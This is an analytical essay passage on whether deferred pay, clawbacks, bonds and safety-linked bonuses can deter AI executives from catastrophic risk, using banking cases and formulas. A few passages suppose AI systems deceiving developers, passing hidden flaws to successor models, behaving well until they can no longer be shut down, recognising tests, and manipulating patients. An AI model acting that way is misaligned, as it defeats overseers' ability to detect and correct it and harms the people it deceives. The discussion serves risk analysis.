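The main evidence for the change was an internal study of how long banks took to discover the results of bad decisions. Banks discovered less than half of these results within three years and 70% within four. The regulators called the findings indicative because the analysts had to make assumptions to match different sets of bank reports. The figures also leave out results that nobody has discovered.

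Banks complained that long deferral made it difficult to hire people, including from technology companies. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), who studied staff pay at six large UK banks, found some evidence that deferral rules had raised bankers' total pay. The regulators also worried that banks were moving pay from bonuses into salaries, which cannot be cancelled when something goes wrong.

The PRA argued that other rules would deal with much of the harm that appears late. Banks are expected to stop releasing pay to anyone under investigation, and they can cancel a person's deferred pay from other years. An executive who stays at the bank and gets the same award every year, released in equal parts over four years, has two and a half years' worth of awards outstanding just after each new one. That executive could still lose money over a decision made ten years ago. Someone who resigns gets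 no new awards, and after four years has no deferred pay left to cancel.

An ordinary bank may reasonably accept missing 30% of problems in exchange for simpler rules and easier hiring, because it can usually pay for the problems it discovers late. This tradeoff would be much worse if the problems that take longest to appear included catastrophes.

When AI company stock vests quarterly, as at Anthropic, executives receive the first instalments within months, while a UK bank must wait a year before releasing the first part of a deferred bonus. The bank must also be able to cancel the rest for misconduct or poor risk management.

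### How many disasters four years would catch

Suppose a hidden disaster is equally likely to come to light in any given month, however long it has already stayed hidden. If the average delay is m years and the company holds back pay for T years, the share of disasters that appear in time is

D = 1 − e^(−T/m)

With four years of deferral, D is about 86% if the average delay is two years and about 33% if it is ten. In the running example, the executive could gain $5 billion or lose $25 billion. If the company recovers nothing after releasing the pay, a D of 33% reduces the expected penalty for a disaster to about $8.2 billion and raises the executive's risk threshold from 16.7% to about 38%.

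Releasing the money in instalments makes this worse, because the early instalments are at risk for less time. The table is based on the generous assumption that the company can cancel the executive's whole $25 billion until each release date.

| When the company releases the pay | Disasters caught, average delay 2 years | Disasters caught, average delay 10 years | Executive's threshold, average delay 10 years |
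|---|---|---|---|
| All after ten years | 99% | 63% | 24% |
| Equal parts, years three to seven (old UK minimum) | 90% | 39% | 34% |
| All after four years | 86% | 33% | 38% |
| Equal yearly parts over four years (new UK minimum) | 67% | 22% | 48% |
| Equal quarterly parts over four years | 59% | 19% | 52% |

To catch 90% of disasters before a bonus is released, a company would have to defer the bonus for about 2.3 times the average delay before a disaster appears. If that average is ten years, the deferral is 23 years, and few executives would think of a bonus that far off as pay.

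These thresholds may be too low because they assume that the executive gains nothing from a release that ends in disaster. If the disaster takes nine years to appear, the executive may have sold at the higher price long before. Counting that gain changes the threshold to G/(D × (G + K)), or about 51% when D is 33%. When D is below one in six, the release makes the executive richer on average even if disaster is certain.

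The assumption that problems are discovered at a steady rate is also doubtful. British banks discovered 70% of problems within four years. At a steady rate, that would imply an average delay of 3.3 years, with about 60% discovered within three years, but the actual share was below half. Bad decisions at banks apparently took some time to cause visible trouble, and a good deal of it then appeared in the fourth year.

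Short deferral is much less useful when risks take a few years to start appearing. If the average delay is still ten years but no risk can appear in the first three, a four-year deferral covers only one year in which risks can appear, and D drops from 33% to about 13%. Nobody has measured these delays for AI, so a board choosing a deferral period would be guessing at both the average delay and the shape of the distribution.

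### If dangerous AI arrives by 2028

Recent forecasts put dangerous AI systems much closer than much of the worry about short deferral assumes. An executive who cut safety research in 2015 might have expected the consequences in 2045, and no pay contract lasts that long. But the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

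If they are right, four-year deferral may be long enough for many of the decisions that matter. A company that awarded stock in November 2026 and deferred it for four years could still cancel it in late 2030. If disasters take an average of one year to appear, a four-year deferral catches 98% of them and the executive's threshold is 16.9%, almost the same as if every disaster appeared in time. Even quarterly vesting over four years would catch 78%, if the board could cancel the stock.

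The horizon argument is weaker than it was when most people expected dangerous AI to be decades away, so the case against pay should not depend heavily on it. The other problems remain. A threshold of 16.9% is still about 1,400 times society's threshold for extinction, and a board cannot cancel deferred pay after an extinction, however early it happens.

Short AI timelines could also weaken the incentive from deferred pay. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2028 may doubt that a payment due in 2030 will be worth much. If the executive's gain also arrives in 2030, they will discount the reward and the penalty equally, and the threshold won't change. The threshold rises if the executive can take the gain early, for example by selling stock soon after a launch.

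### AI harms that would still appear late

The forecasts are about when powerful AI will exist. A model could be released in 2027 and do its worst damage in 2035. At least three kinds of harm could easily appear only after a four-year deferral has ended.

One delayed risk comes from released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a company publishes them, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot take them back. A model that is fairly harmless at first may become dangerous when someone retrains it on virology data or connects it to better tools. The formula's steady rate suits this case quite well, since misuse could happen in any year. If the chance is 5% a year, the average delay is 20 years, and only 18% of disasters would happen before a four-year deferral ends.

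Theft can stay hidden for longer because the thief benefits from secrecy. A government that copied a model's weights in 2027 might use them for years to find weaknesses in other countries' power grids. The executive who had postponed a security upgrade to save money would collect the deferred pay before anyone knew about the theft. Even after an attack, investigators might struggle to show which company's model the attackers had used.

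Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. AI companies use existing models to write code, produce training data and test new systems. If a model has a hidden tendency to deceive its developers, it might pass that tendency on, or fail to detect it when testing its successor. The harm might appear only three or four generations later, when the systems have far more power. In the worst case, an AI system behaves well on purpose while people can still shut it down. Years without an incident would then be no evidence of safety, and the deferral period would end before the danger appeared.

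The length of these delays is uncertain. If progress is rapid, four generations of models could arrive within two years, and ordinary deferral would cover the delays. Released weights are the clearest exception, because they remain available however fast the rest of the field moves.

### What bank executives lost in 2008

The financial crisis offers a partial test, since bank executives held a lot of stock when the risks they had taken surfaced. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had received from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. The totals were about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, more than the executives' shares had been worth at the start of the period. The executives came out well ahead, even though the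 collapse wiped out most of what they still held. The paper disputed the common view that pay could not have been the problem because the people in charge had lost fortunes.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) reached a less damning conclusion in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, which covered nearly a hundred American banks. The chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis, and they lost an average of at least $31 million each. The median loss was a little over $5 million. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggested they did worse. Large cash bonuses and option awards did not predict worse results.

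Both sets of findings can be true. An executive who starts with $100 million of stock and sells $150 million over eight years can then lose $200 million in a crash and still be richer than at the start. The researchers disagree about how this affected executives' decisions. Bebchuk and colleagues stressed that regular cash-outs rewarded short-term results that later disappeared. Fahlenbrach and Stulz thought the chiefs had believed the risks were good for shareholders. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2016), in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers’ Risk-Taking*, noted that bank shareholders may want more risk than is good for the public because governments rescue failing banks. A chief with a large stake would then take more risk on their behalf.

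Bear Stearns and Lehman are good evidence that executives can take out enormous sums before a risk appears. But they are only two banks and both failed, so we can't conclude from them that this kind of pay caused failure. In the wider sample, many executives keep their stock long after they are free to sell it. Anthropic's founders have done the same so far, each selling about 1.4% of their stake in the public offering. The actual horizon for people like them may be much longer than the vesting schedule.

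But the wider sample also gives reason to doubt that longer deferral would make executives careful. The bank chiefs took the risks even though they had a great deal to lose, and they still held it when the crisis came. If they did not see the danger, making them wait longer for their pay would not have helped, and the same is true of an overconfident head of an AI company.

### Whether mandatory deferral reduced risk

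Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared banks with other UK companies before and after Britain introduced a pay code for banks in 2010. Measures of systemic risk, the danger that one company's trouble spreads through the financial system, rose in both groups after 2010, but less at the banks. More bank chiefs also left without being forced out. This is probably the best direct evidence that such rules work, but it cannot isolate the effect of deferral, because the code changed other parts of pay at the same time and banks were also adjusting to new capital rules.

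Jokivuolle and colleagues were more pessimistic about deferral. They fitted a model of bankers' bonuses to data on 85 American banks from just before the crisis. In the model, bankers receive a share of profits in good years and lose nothing in bad ones. Suppose a bank makes $100 million or loses $60 million each year with equal chances, and the banker gets 1% of any profit. Over two years, annual bonuses total $1 million on average, while a single bonus on the combined result averages $700,000. If the banker takes more risk, so that the bank makes $140 million or loses $100 million each year, the average total from annual bonuses rises by $400,000 and the average combined bonus by $200,000. Basing the bonus on two years together halves the banker's gain from the extra risk but does not eliminate it.

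In their simulations, stretching the bonus period to two or five years did not make bankers cut risk, because doing so was costly and they had no reason to bear the cost. Capping the bonus at the level of salary reduced the swings in bank earnings by 13% on average. This fits the earlier point that reducing an executive's gain can curb risk-taking more than adding to the loss. However, the simulations treat deferral as a longer period for measuring profit and leave out the power to cancel a bonus when misconduct comes to light. They therefore provide little evidence about a contract that lets an AI company's board cancel stock after a serious incident.

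Deferral imposed by a regulator can also fail because shareholders can change the rest of the contract in response. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) treats the rule as a kind of tax, since making executives wait longer for their pay raises the cost of motivating them. The effect on care depends on whether the rule raises the cost of careful management more or less than the cost of careless management. A moderate rule reliably leads to more care only when executives have good offers elsewhere. Otherwise, the result depends on how quickly information about failures arrives. In the model, a very strict rule always leads shareholders to settle for less care, because more care requires a bigger bonus and a long delay makes a big bonus very expensive.

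AI companies compete fiercely for senior people, so by this account a moderate deferral rule might do some good. A 23-year wait, long enough for most disasters to appear if they take ten years on average, could well be strict enough to backfire. The model assumes that the people setting the pay care only about shareholders' returns. But a board like Anthropic's, most of whose members are chosen by a trust with no financial stake, might pay the extra cost and still insist on the care.

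## Why clawbacks fail after a catastrophe

Once a company has released an executive's pay, it can punish a bad decision only by getting the money back. In the formula for the executive's expected loss, C is the share the company recovers. The executive repays something only if an event named in the contract as a trigger occurs, the executive is found responsible, repayment is ordered, the order is enforced, and the executive's assets are still within reach.

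Suppose an AI company releases a model in 2027. Its chief executive receives $100 million of stock the next year and sells it, and in 2033 criminals use the model to shut down a power grid. The company can claw back the $100 million only if the contract covers that kind of incident. Investigators also have to show that the model made the attack possible and, under most contracts, that the executive did something wrong. Whoever runs the company by then has to demand the money, and a court has to enforce the demand if the executive refuses. To repay it all, the executive must still have $100 million.

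The company recovers the pay only if all five of these steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the company has a 33% chance of recovering the pay. At 72% a step, that chance falls to about a fifth.

| Step | Payable harm | Catastrophe beyond the company's means | Extinction or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Works if the contract names AI incidents | Works if investigators can trace the disaster to the company | Nobody is left to invoke the clause |
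| Finding of responsibility | Slow and open to dispute | Harder, because several companies and users may share the blame | No investigators |
| Order to repay | The board may be reluctant to pursue a colleague | A receiver or government may have to act, and needs the legal power | No board or court |
| Enforcement | Courts work | Courts work, but may take years | None |
| Assets within reach | Whatever the executive has kept | The same sum, now tiny beside the harm | Money has no use |

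A disaster that bankrupts the company may make a clawback order more likely, because the receiver who takes over has less reason than the old board to protect the former chief executive.

### The American clawback rule

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have a clawback policy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the requirement, Rule 10D-1, in 2022. Listed companies had to comply by 1 December 2023, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards* (2023), and an exchange can delist those that do not.

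The SEC's clawback rule applies when a company has to restate its accounts, meaning that it must correct financial results it has already published. The company must then recover any pay that executives received because of the wrong figures during the three completed financial years before it needed the correction. If a chief executive got a $2 million bonus for reported revenue and would have got $1.2 million on the corrected figure, the company must recover $800,000. This applies even to executives who did not contribute to the error, because the aim, according to an SEC explanation quoted by the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2022), is to recover pay awarded in error. The rule also forbids the company to reimburse executives for what they have to return.

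An AI disaster would not normally trigger the rule. If a model caused $50 billion of damage in 2029, the company would record the loss in 2029 and its earlier accounts would still be correct. The company might have to restate its accounts if it had known about the damage and hidden it. Even then, the executives would return only the pay that depended on the false figures, however large the disaster was.

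The rule also covers only pay that depends on a financial measure, including the share price. According to a legal note on Mondaq, it usually excludes salary, bonuses tied only to operational targets, and stock that vests with time alone. Anthropic therefore probably wouldn't have to recover Dario and Daniela Amodei's stock units, even after an accounting scandal. Elon Musk's awards are easier to recover because they have market-value targets, but only if SpaceX has to restate its accounts.

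A board can write a stricter policy that is triggered by serious AI incidents and looks back ten years. Nothing reported so far about Anthropic's contracts shows that its board has done so. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the 33 exhibits filed with the company's registration statement. Rijo lists equity plans, severance terms and an indemnification agreement among the material contracts, but no separate recovery policy.

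That is weak evidence that Anthropic lacks a stricter policy. The equity plans could contain a recovery clause, and Goodwin's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Disclosure and Recovery* (2022) notes that companies file their policies with the annual report, which Anthropic has not yet had to file as a listed company. The exhibits do include one forfeiture clause, under which employees lose a special class of stock if they join a competitor. That stock carries votes but no money, and the founders do not receive it.

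If Anthropic did adopt a safety clawback, executives could seek reimbursement under the indemnification agreement. The SEC's ban on reimbursing executives applies only to pay recovered after an accounting restatement, so a board that wanted executives to bear the loss from a safety clawback would have to prohibit reimbursement in its own policy.

### What banks got back

Wells Fargo is close to the best case for clawbacks. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. After regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, the board cancelled $41 million of unvested stock held by John Stumpf, the chief executive, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. In April 2017, after a six-month investigation, the board cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's options and recovered $28 million that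 Stumpf had received a year earlier.

All five steps worked because money could compensate for the harm, the bank stayed profitable and the board had a detailed report assigning blame. Even so, about $107 million of the $135 million the two executives lost was forfeited pay that they had not yet received or used. Only the remaining $28 million was a clawback, and it went back just one year, although the sales abuses had lasted more than a decade.

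Less than two weeks before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its chief executive, Greg Becker, sold about $3.6 million of stock under a plan set up in January. The bank paid its staff their annual bonuses hours before regulators seized it. In May, Becker told a Senate committee that he would cooperate with the regulators' review of pay, but he did not promise to return any. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over the bank, had no explicit power to claw back pay in an ordinary bank failure. The Senate Banking Committee approved a bill to grant that power by 21 votes to 2, but that Congress did not pass it.

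The FDIC instead had to sue for damages, which requires proving serious mismanagement. In January 2025, it sued Becker and 16 other former officers and directors for billions of dollars. It had first estimated that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, so even recovering all of the executives' pay would have covered very little of the loss.

Credit Suisse is the clearest example for comparing cancelling pay with recovering it. UBS took over the bank in March 2023 in a rescue backed by the Swiss state. In the previous ten years, Credit Suisse had lost 3.2 billion Swiss francs and paid out 32 billion in bonuses (Rotzinger, 2026, *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen*). The finance ministry ordered the bank to cancel all outstanding bonuses for the executive board, half for managers one level down and a quarter for those two levels down.

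The order applied to about 1,000 people, but the Federal Department of Finance's *Federal Council measures concerning variable remuneration at Credit Suisse/UBS* put the reduction in bonuses earned up to the end of 2022 at only 50 to 60 million francs, less than 0.2% of what the bank had paid out in ten years. The ministry could not order managers to return money they had already received. It could only tell the bank to look into recovering it, and Swissinfo's *Former Credit Suisse executives can keep bonuses* later reported the bank's conclusion that a clawback would probably fail.

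Even cancelling unpaid bonuses took more than three years to settle. Twelve former Credit Suisse managers, none of whom had sat on the executive board, appealed and won in May 2025. The Federal Administrative Court held that the bonuses were contractual claims protected by the constitution, and that the banking law allowed only temporary measures while state aid lasted (*No bonus reductions for former CS Managers*, 2025). The court also found no proof that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks through wrongdoing, although it did not treat responsibility as legally decisive.

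The bonuses stayed frozen during the next appeal. In October 2026 the Federal Supreme Court reversed the judgment (La Télé, *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale*, 2026). It held that the banking law allowed the cuts and that public money should not pay for bonuses from the period when the crisis was developing. The bank's later repayment of the emergency loans did not affect the decision.

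The government won because the law already named an easily observed trigger, state aid to a systemically important bank, and did not require proof of each manager's guilt. An AI company could copy this by making a serious incident the trigger. But careful executives would then lose pay along with careless ones, which weakens the reward for taking care.

Credit Suisse's staff lost far more from the fall in its share price than from the ministry's order. Their deferred pay was worth 2.76 billion francs when the bank awarded it and 635 million by the time of the order. That loss of more than 2 billion francs fell on all employees, not just the managers covered by the order, but it was roughly forty times what the ministry took and didn't require a court. For executives who still hold their stock, a falling share price is a much more reliable penalty than a legal claim.

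The ministry also stopped short of cutting everyone's bonuses because it feared that valuable staff would leave during the rescue. An AI company trying to contain a dangerous system would have the same problem, because the people it might want to penalise could be the ones who know how to shut the system down.

Bankers sometimes return money without a court order, but a company cannot count on this from an executive who denies wrongdoing. *Former UBS managers hand back bonuses* describes how people who had left UBS waived or repaid 70 million francs during the 2008 financial crisis, including 12 million that Peter Wuffli, a former head of the bank, declined to take.

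### Money the company can no longer reach

An executive who has to repay $100 million may not have it. In California, income tax takes roughly half of a very large stock award when it vests. Under Rule 10D-1, the company must demand the pre-tax amount, so the executive would have to replace the half that went to tax with other money. The executive may also have spent the money or lost it on another investment.

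Trusts put money further out of reach because the trustees own it, even when they manage it for the executive's children. Some American states, including Nevada and Delaware, let people set up trusts for their own benefit that later creditors struggle to reach. Courts can undo transfers meant to cheat creditors, but time limits apply, and a gift made years before anyone had a claim will usually stand. Stock that a founder has donated to charity is also out of reach because the founder no longer owns it, even if they keep some control over its votes.

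Ordinary clawback clauses also leave out the stock that founders own outright, which is most of what they have.

In the running example, if disasters take ten years on average to appear, a third of them appear before a four-year deferral ends. If the company recovers a fifth of the pay in the other cases, the expected penalty for a disaster rises from about $8.2 billion to $11.6 billion, and the executive's risk threshold falls from about 38% to about 30%. Recovering half would lower the threshold to 23%.

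The bank cases suggest that a fifth is too high an estimate. Even recovering every dollar would only bring the threshold back to 16.7%, still well above society's 9.1% for the $10 trillion pandemic and 0.012% for extinction.

### Why a money penalty adds nothing in an extinction

Better contracts or laws could reduce the practical problems described so far. But even a perfect clawback could not penalize executives after human extinction, because they would be dead and losing money would make them no worse off.

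Let U(W) be how good the executive's life is with wealth W, and let U(dead) be the value the executive places on being dead along with everyone else. A release would add G to the executive's wealth if it succeeded, but has a probability q of causing extinction. The executive goes ahead when

(1 − q) × U(W + G) + q × U(dead) > U(W)

A clause that takes F dollars from the executive after a disaster could change only U(dead), which does not depend on wealth. The clause therefore gives the executive no additional reason to hold back, whether F is $1 million or $41 trillion. This would be true even if a computer program could delete the executive's money after the last court had closed.

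An executive who expects others to survive them may care a great deal about leaving money to their children or to a charity, so a penalty on their estate could influence them. A penalty for extinction could not influence them in this way, because no one would be left to inherit.

The executive does lose the enjoyment of $25 billion in stock by dying, but an executive who values staying alive at $100 billion, as in the earlier example, has already included that enjoyment in the figure. Treating the lost stock as a separate penalty would count it twice.

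If society collapses but some people survive, the executive might still own valuable assets, such as a shelter and a store of food. No one could recover these, because no court would be left to enforce a clawback clause.

Clawbacks can reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because the same precautions often guard against both small and large disasters. An executive who fears losing $100 million over a hospital cyberattack may pay for better security, which could also stop a hostile government from stealing a model capable of much greater harm. But clawbacks give the executive no reason to spend more on security than the smaller disasters justify, or to guard against a danger with no smaller version, such as an AI system that behaves well until nobody can shut it down.

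### Escrow and bonds

Escrow means giving money to a neutral third party, who pays it out only when certain conditions have been met. A bond is a sum the executive posts before an AI release and loses if the release causes a disaster. Either would keep the assets from disappearing, since the executive could not spend the money, give it away or move it into a trust.

Escrow improves on a clawback for disasters that leave courts working. If the executive in the running example put the whole $25 billion in escrow for 23 years, the escrow would last long enough to catch 90% of disasters with an average delay of ten years. The threshold would drop to about 18%. Someone would still have to decide whether the company's model caused the disaster, but the executive could no longer win just by delaying the case.

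The threat of losing a deposit doesn't deter an executive from risking extinction, for the same reason that a clawback doesn't. The executive gets the money back if the world survives and has no use for it otherwise. From a selfish point of view, the only cost of the deposit is having the money locked up.

Tying up the executive's money can still restrain them. Suppose the company requires the executive to post a $10 billion cash bond before a risky release and returns it ten years later without interest. If the executive could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the returned $10 billion is worth about $6.1 billion today, so posting the bond costs them $3.9 billion. Their gain from the release shrinks from $5 billion to $1.1 billion. For an executive who values staying alive at $100 billion, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 4.8% to about 1.1%.

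The whole effect comes from the cost of posting the bond, which the executive bears while still alive. If the executive could post stock and keep its returns, that cost would nearly vanish and the threshold would go back towards 4.8%. The threat of losing the bond after an extinction has no effect in either case.

### The end-of-the-world bet

The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran into the same problem when they wanted to bet on whether AI would destroy the world. Yudkowsky thought it might well, but if he was right, he could not collect his winnings afterward. Caplan therefore paid him $100 upfront (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans still live on the surface of the Earth.

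Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% after inflation, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of extinction by 2030 is above roughly 35%. Caplan has since made the same bet with Greg Colbourn, who is also very worried about AI. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 at the start of 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years is a return of more than 18% a year.

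One objection to these bets is that the pessimist gains only by using the money before the world ends. If Yudkowsky kept the $100 in a bank account, along with enough to cover the repayment, the bet would do him no good even if he were right. Colbourn's larger bet partly avoids this problem. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an upfront payment of €10,000, donated to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The money could do some good before any disaster.

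With an AI release, the public is in Yudkowsky's position. Promises to compensate the public or punish the executive after extinction are worthless to the public. Only money paid beforehand can make the executive worse off or the public safer.

### Charging the executive before a release

A pay contract could copy the first half of the bet. Each time the chief executive wanted to release a powerful model, an outside assessor would estimate the chance that it would cause extinction. The executive would give up stock in proportion to that chance, and the company would immediately spend the proceeds on, for example, safety research or pandemic defences. The executive would not get the money back if the release went well, and the board could not make up the loss with a bigger award the next year.

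The advantage of charging beforehand is that the sums become payable. Nobody could pay the $41 trillion penalty that would make the executive in the running example weigh extinction as society does. But the executive could pay its expected value in advance:

charge = q × $41 trillion

The charge is $41 million for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and $4.1 billion for a one-in-10,000 chance, both less than the executive's $5 billion gain. At about one in 8,200, society's threshold, the charge equals the gain, and a selfish executive has no financial reason to go ahead. For any release that society would want, the charge is less than the gain.

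Collecting the payment from a founder would be difficult. The roughly $240 million of stock units that each Amodei received in 2026 would cover a risk of no more than about one in 170,000, even if none of the units had vested. For a larger risk, founders would have to agree in advance to give up shares they already own. They would have to do this before the release raised the shares' value, or borrow against the expected gain.

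The charge also depends on the estimate of q. The person who bet €10,000 against Colbourn put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, while Colbourn thought the chance of doom after artificial general intelligence arrives was about 90%. For a single release, the first figure gives a charge of $4.1 million and the second gives about $37 trillion.

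## Whether pay can be tied to safety measurements or insurance prices

Any scheme that rewards or penalises executives before a disaster, while the money still matters to them, works only if someone can estimate the risk. This includes charging them before a release. A board could award more stock when the estimated risk falls and less when it rises. It could get the estimate from measurements made by the company and its auditors, or from outsiders such as insurers who lose money if they get the risk wrong.

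### AI and security goals in bonuses

Few companies tie executive pay to AI, and most of those reward executives for using more of it. In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements, the documents in which American public companies disclose pay. Only 58 of the companies included AI in executive incentives in 2026, and about seven of those used an explicit AI metric. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social goal with a measure of how widely its staff used AI, worth roughly 5% of the annual bonus. But another company's goals for an executive included writing guidelines for AI use and managing AI's risks.

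AI goals usually carry little weight in executive bonuses. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, strategic and individual goals typically decide 20% to 30% of a bonus, and AI is only part of that. But Salesforce tied half of a stock option award to the number of tasks its AI agents complete, which gives executives a reason to let agents do more with fewer checks.

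Microsoft is the best-known example of pay tied to security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior American officials, and a federal review board concluded that the company could have prevented the breach. Microsoft then told Congress that, from July 2024, a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year just ended, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, most of it in stock.

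Cybersecurity suits this kind of goal because attacks are frequent and a board can check whether staff have fixed known weaknesses. A similar goal at an AI company could help prevent the theft of its models. But almost all the Anthropic founders' financial incentive comes from shares they already own, so a security goal in an ordinary annual bonus would hardly matter to them.

### What five clean years can hide

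A bonus for avoiding disasters has a deeper problem, which also affects fund managers' performance fees. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) showed that if investors see only the returns, no performance fee can both reward skilled managers and screen out unskilled ones who hide tail risk.

Suppose a manager with no skill invests $100 million in a gamble that each year has a 10% chance of losing everything and a 90% chance of gaining 11.1%. On average the fund gains nothing, but it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five years, in which case it will have grown by 69%. The manager receives a fifth of any profit at the end of the fifth year. That fee is $13.9 million if the fund survives and $8.2 million on average. Even after delaying the fee for five years, the investors cannot tell whether the profit came from luck or skill.

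The investors could demand a $20 million deposit, which the manager loses if the fund collapses. The 41% chance of losing it costs the manager $8.2 million on average, so the gamble is no longer profitable. But a skilled manager who could earn 69% without the hidden risk could also invest that $20 million privately and make the same $13.9 million. A larger deposit would drive the skilled manager away, while a smaller one would make the gamble profitable again. Raising the fee makes the job more attractive to both managers. Foster and Young found that unskilled managers can still collect substantial fees when investors postpone pay, claw it back or impose penalties.

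An AI company's board faces a similar problem. Suppose it thinks its chief executive is equally likely to be careful, creating no risk of disaster, or careless, creating a 10% risk each year. After five years without a disaster, the board should still think there is a 37% chance that the executive is careless. If the disaster were much rarer, the board would learn almost nothing from five years without one.

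The comparison with fund managers is imperfect. A fund manager can buy a gamble designed to produce a good record, while an AI executive usually takes on hidden risk as a side effect of moving quickly. A careful AI executive may also lack a private investment as good as a skilled fund manager's, so a deposit might work better at an AI company than at a fund.

Investors can do better if they know how the manager makes money. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) made an exception for investors with specific knowledge of the strategy, and the 2010 paper likewise concluded that deferral and clawbacks need to come with transparency about what managers hold and do. For an AI company, this would mean letting someone examine its models, tests and security and estimate the risk directly.

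### Safety scores before two disasters

Even a company that measures safety carefully may measure the wrong danger. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, nine of whom worked for Transocean, the rig's owner. Safety counted for a quarter of Transocean executives' bonuses that year. The company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its statistical measures, and it paid the executives about two thirds of the safety portion. After a public outcry, they donated roughly $250,000 to a fund for the victims' families.

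One of Transocean's measures was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. If 18,000 employees each work 2,000 hours a year, nine deaths raise that rate by only 0.05, and nine fewer sprained wrists would cancel the increase. Transocean also measured how severe incidents could have been, but the safety bonus still paid out. A board can override such a formula, as Transocean's did the previous year when it withheld executives' bonuses after four workers died.

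BP had made a similar mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had treated falling injury rates as evidence that its refineries were safe. But those rates mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls. They were a poor measure of process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and could improve even while a refinery's pipes corroded.

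The panel recommended making a significant part of refinery managers' pay depend on process safety. Useful measures include the number of small leaks and overdue inspections, because engineers know how these can lead to an explosion.

An AI company could choose equally misleading measures. It might pay executives to reduce offensive answers from its chatbot while the model becomes better at helping someone design a pathogen. Better measures would be the share of AI agents' work that the company monitors or the time it takes to fix a security flaw. These would help against known dangers, but researchers understand how an AI system might escape human control much less well than engineers understand how a refinery explodes.

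### Measuring catastrophic risk directly

AI companies have begun to assess that danger themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also lists reasons for doubt. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

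In October, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

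An assessment that would fail to detect a higher risk is a poor basis for pay. Suppose a careful executive has a 95% chance of getting a "low risk" result and a careless one has an 80% chance. Carelessness then costs the executive only 15% of the bonus on average. If taking care would cost the executive $100 million in lost stock gains, the bonus would have to be at least $667 million to make care financially worthwhile.

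Paying for good results could also make the tests less reliable. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An executive whose bonus depended on the results would have one more reason to train models that way.

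### Damages for near misses

Outsiders such as courts could put a price on the risk after a smaller accident. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for harm even when they took reasonable precautions. This would not be enough for harms that Weil calls "practically non-compensable", meaning that victims could not sue or collect damages. These harms include extinction, the collapse of the legal system and disasters too expensive for any company or insurer to cover.

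In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposed punitive damages for near misses, on top of compensation for the victims. For example, an AI system might manipulate patients into joining a dangerous drug trial. The patients could sue for their injuries, but the deception also suggests that the system could have done something much worse. The court would add punitive damages for that risk.

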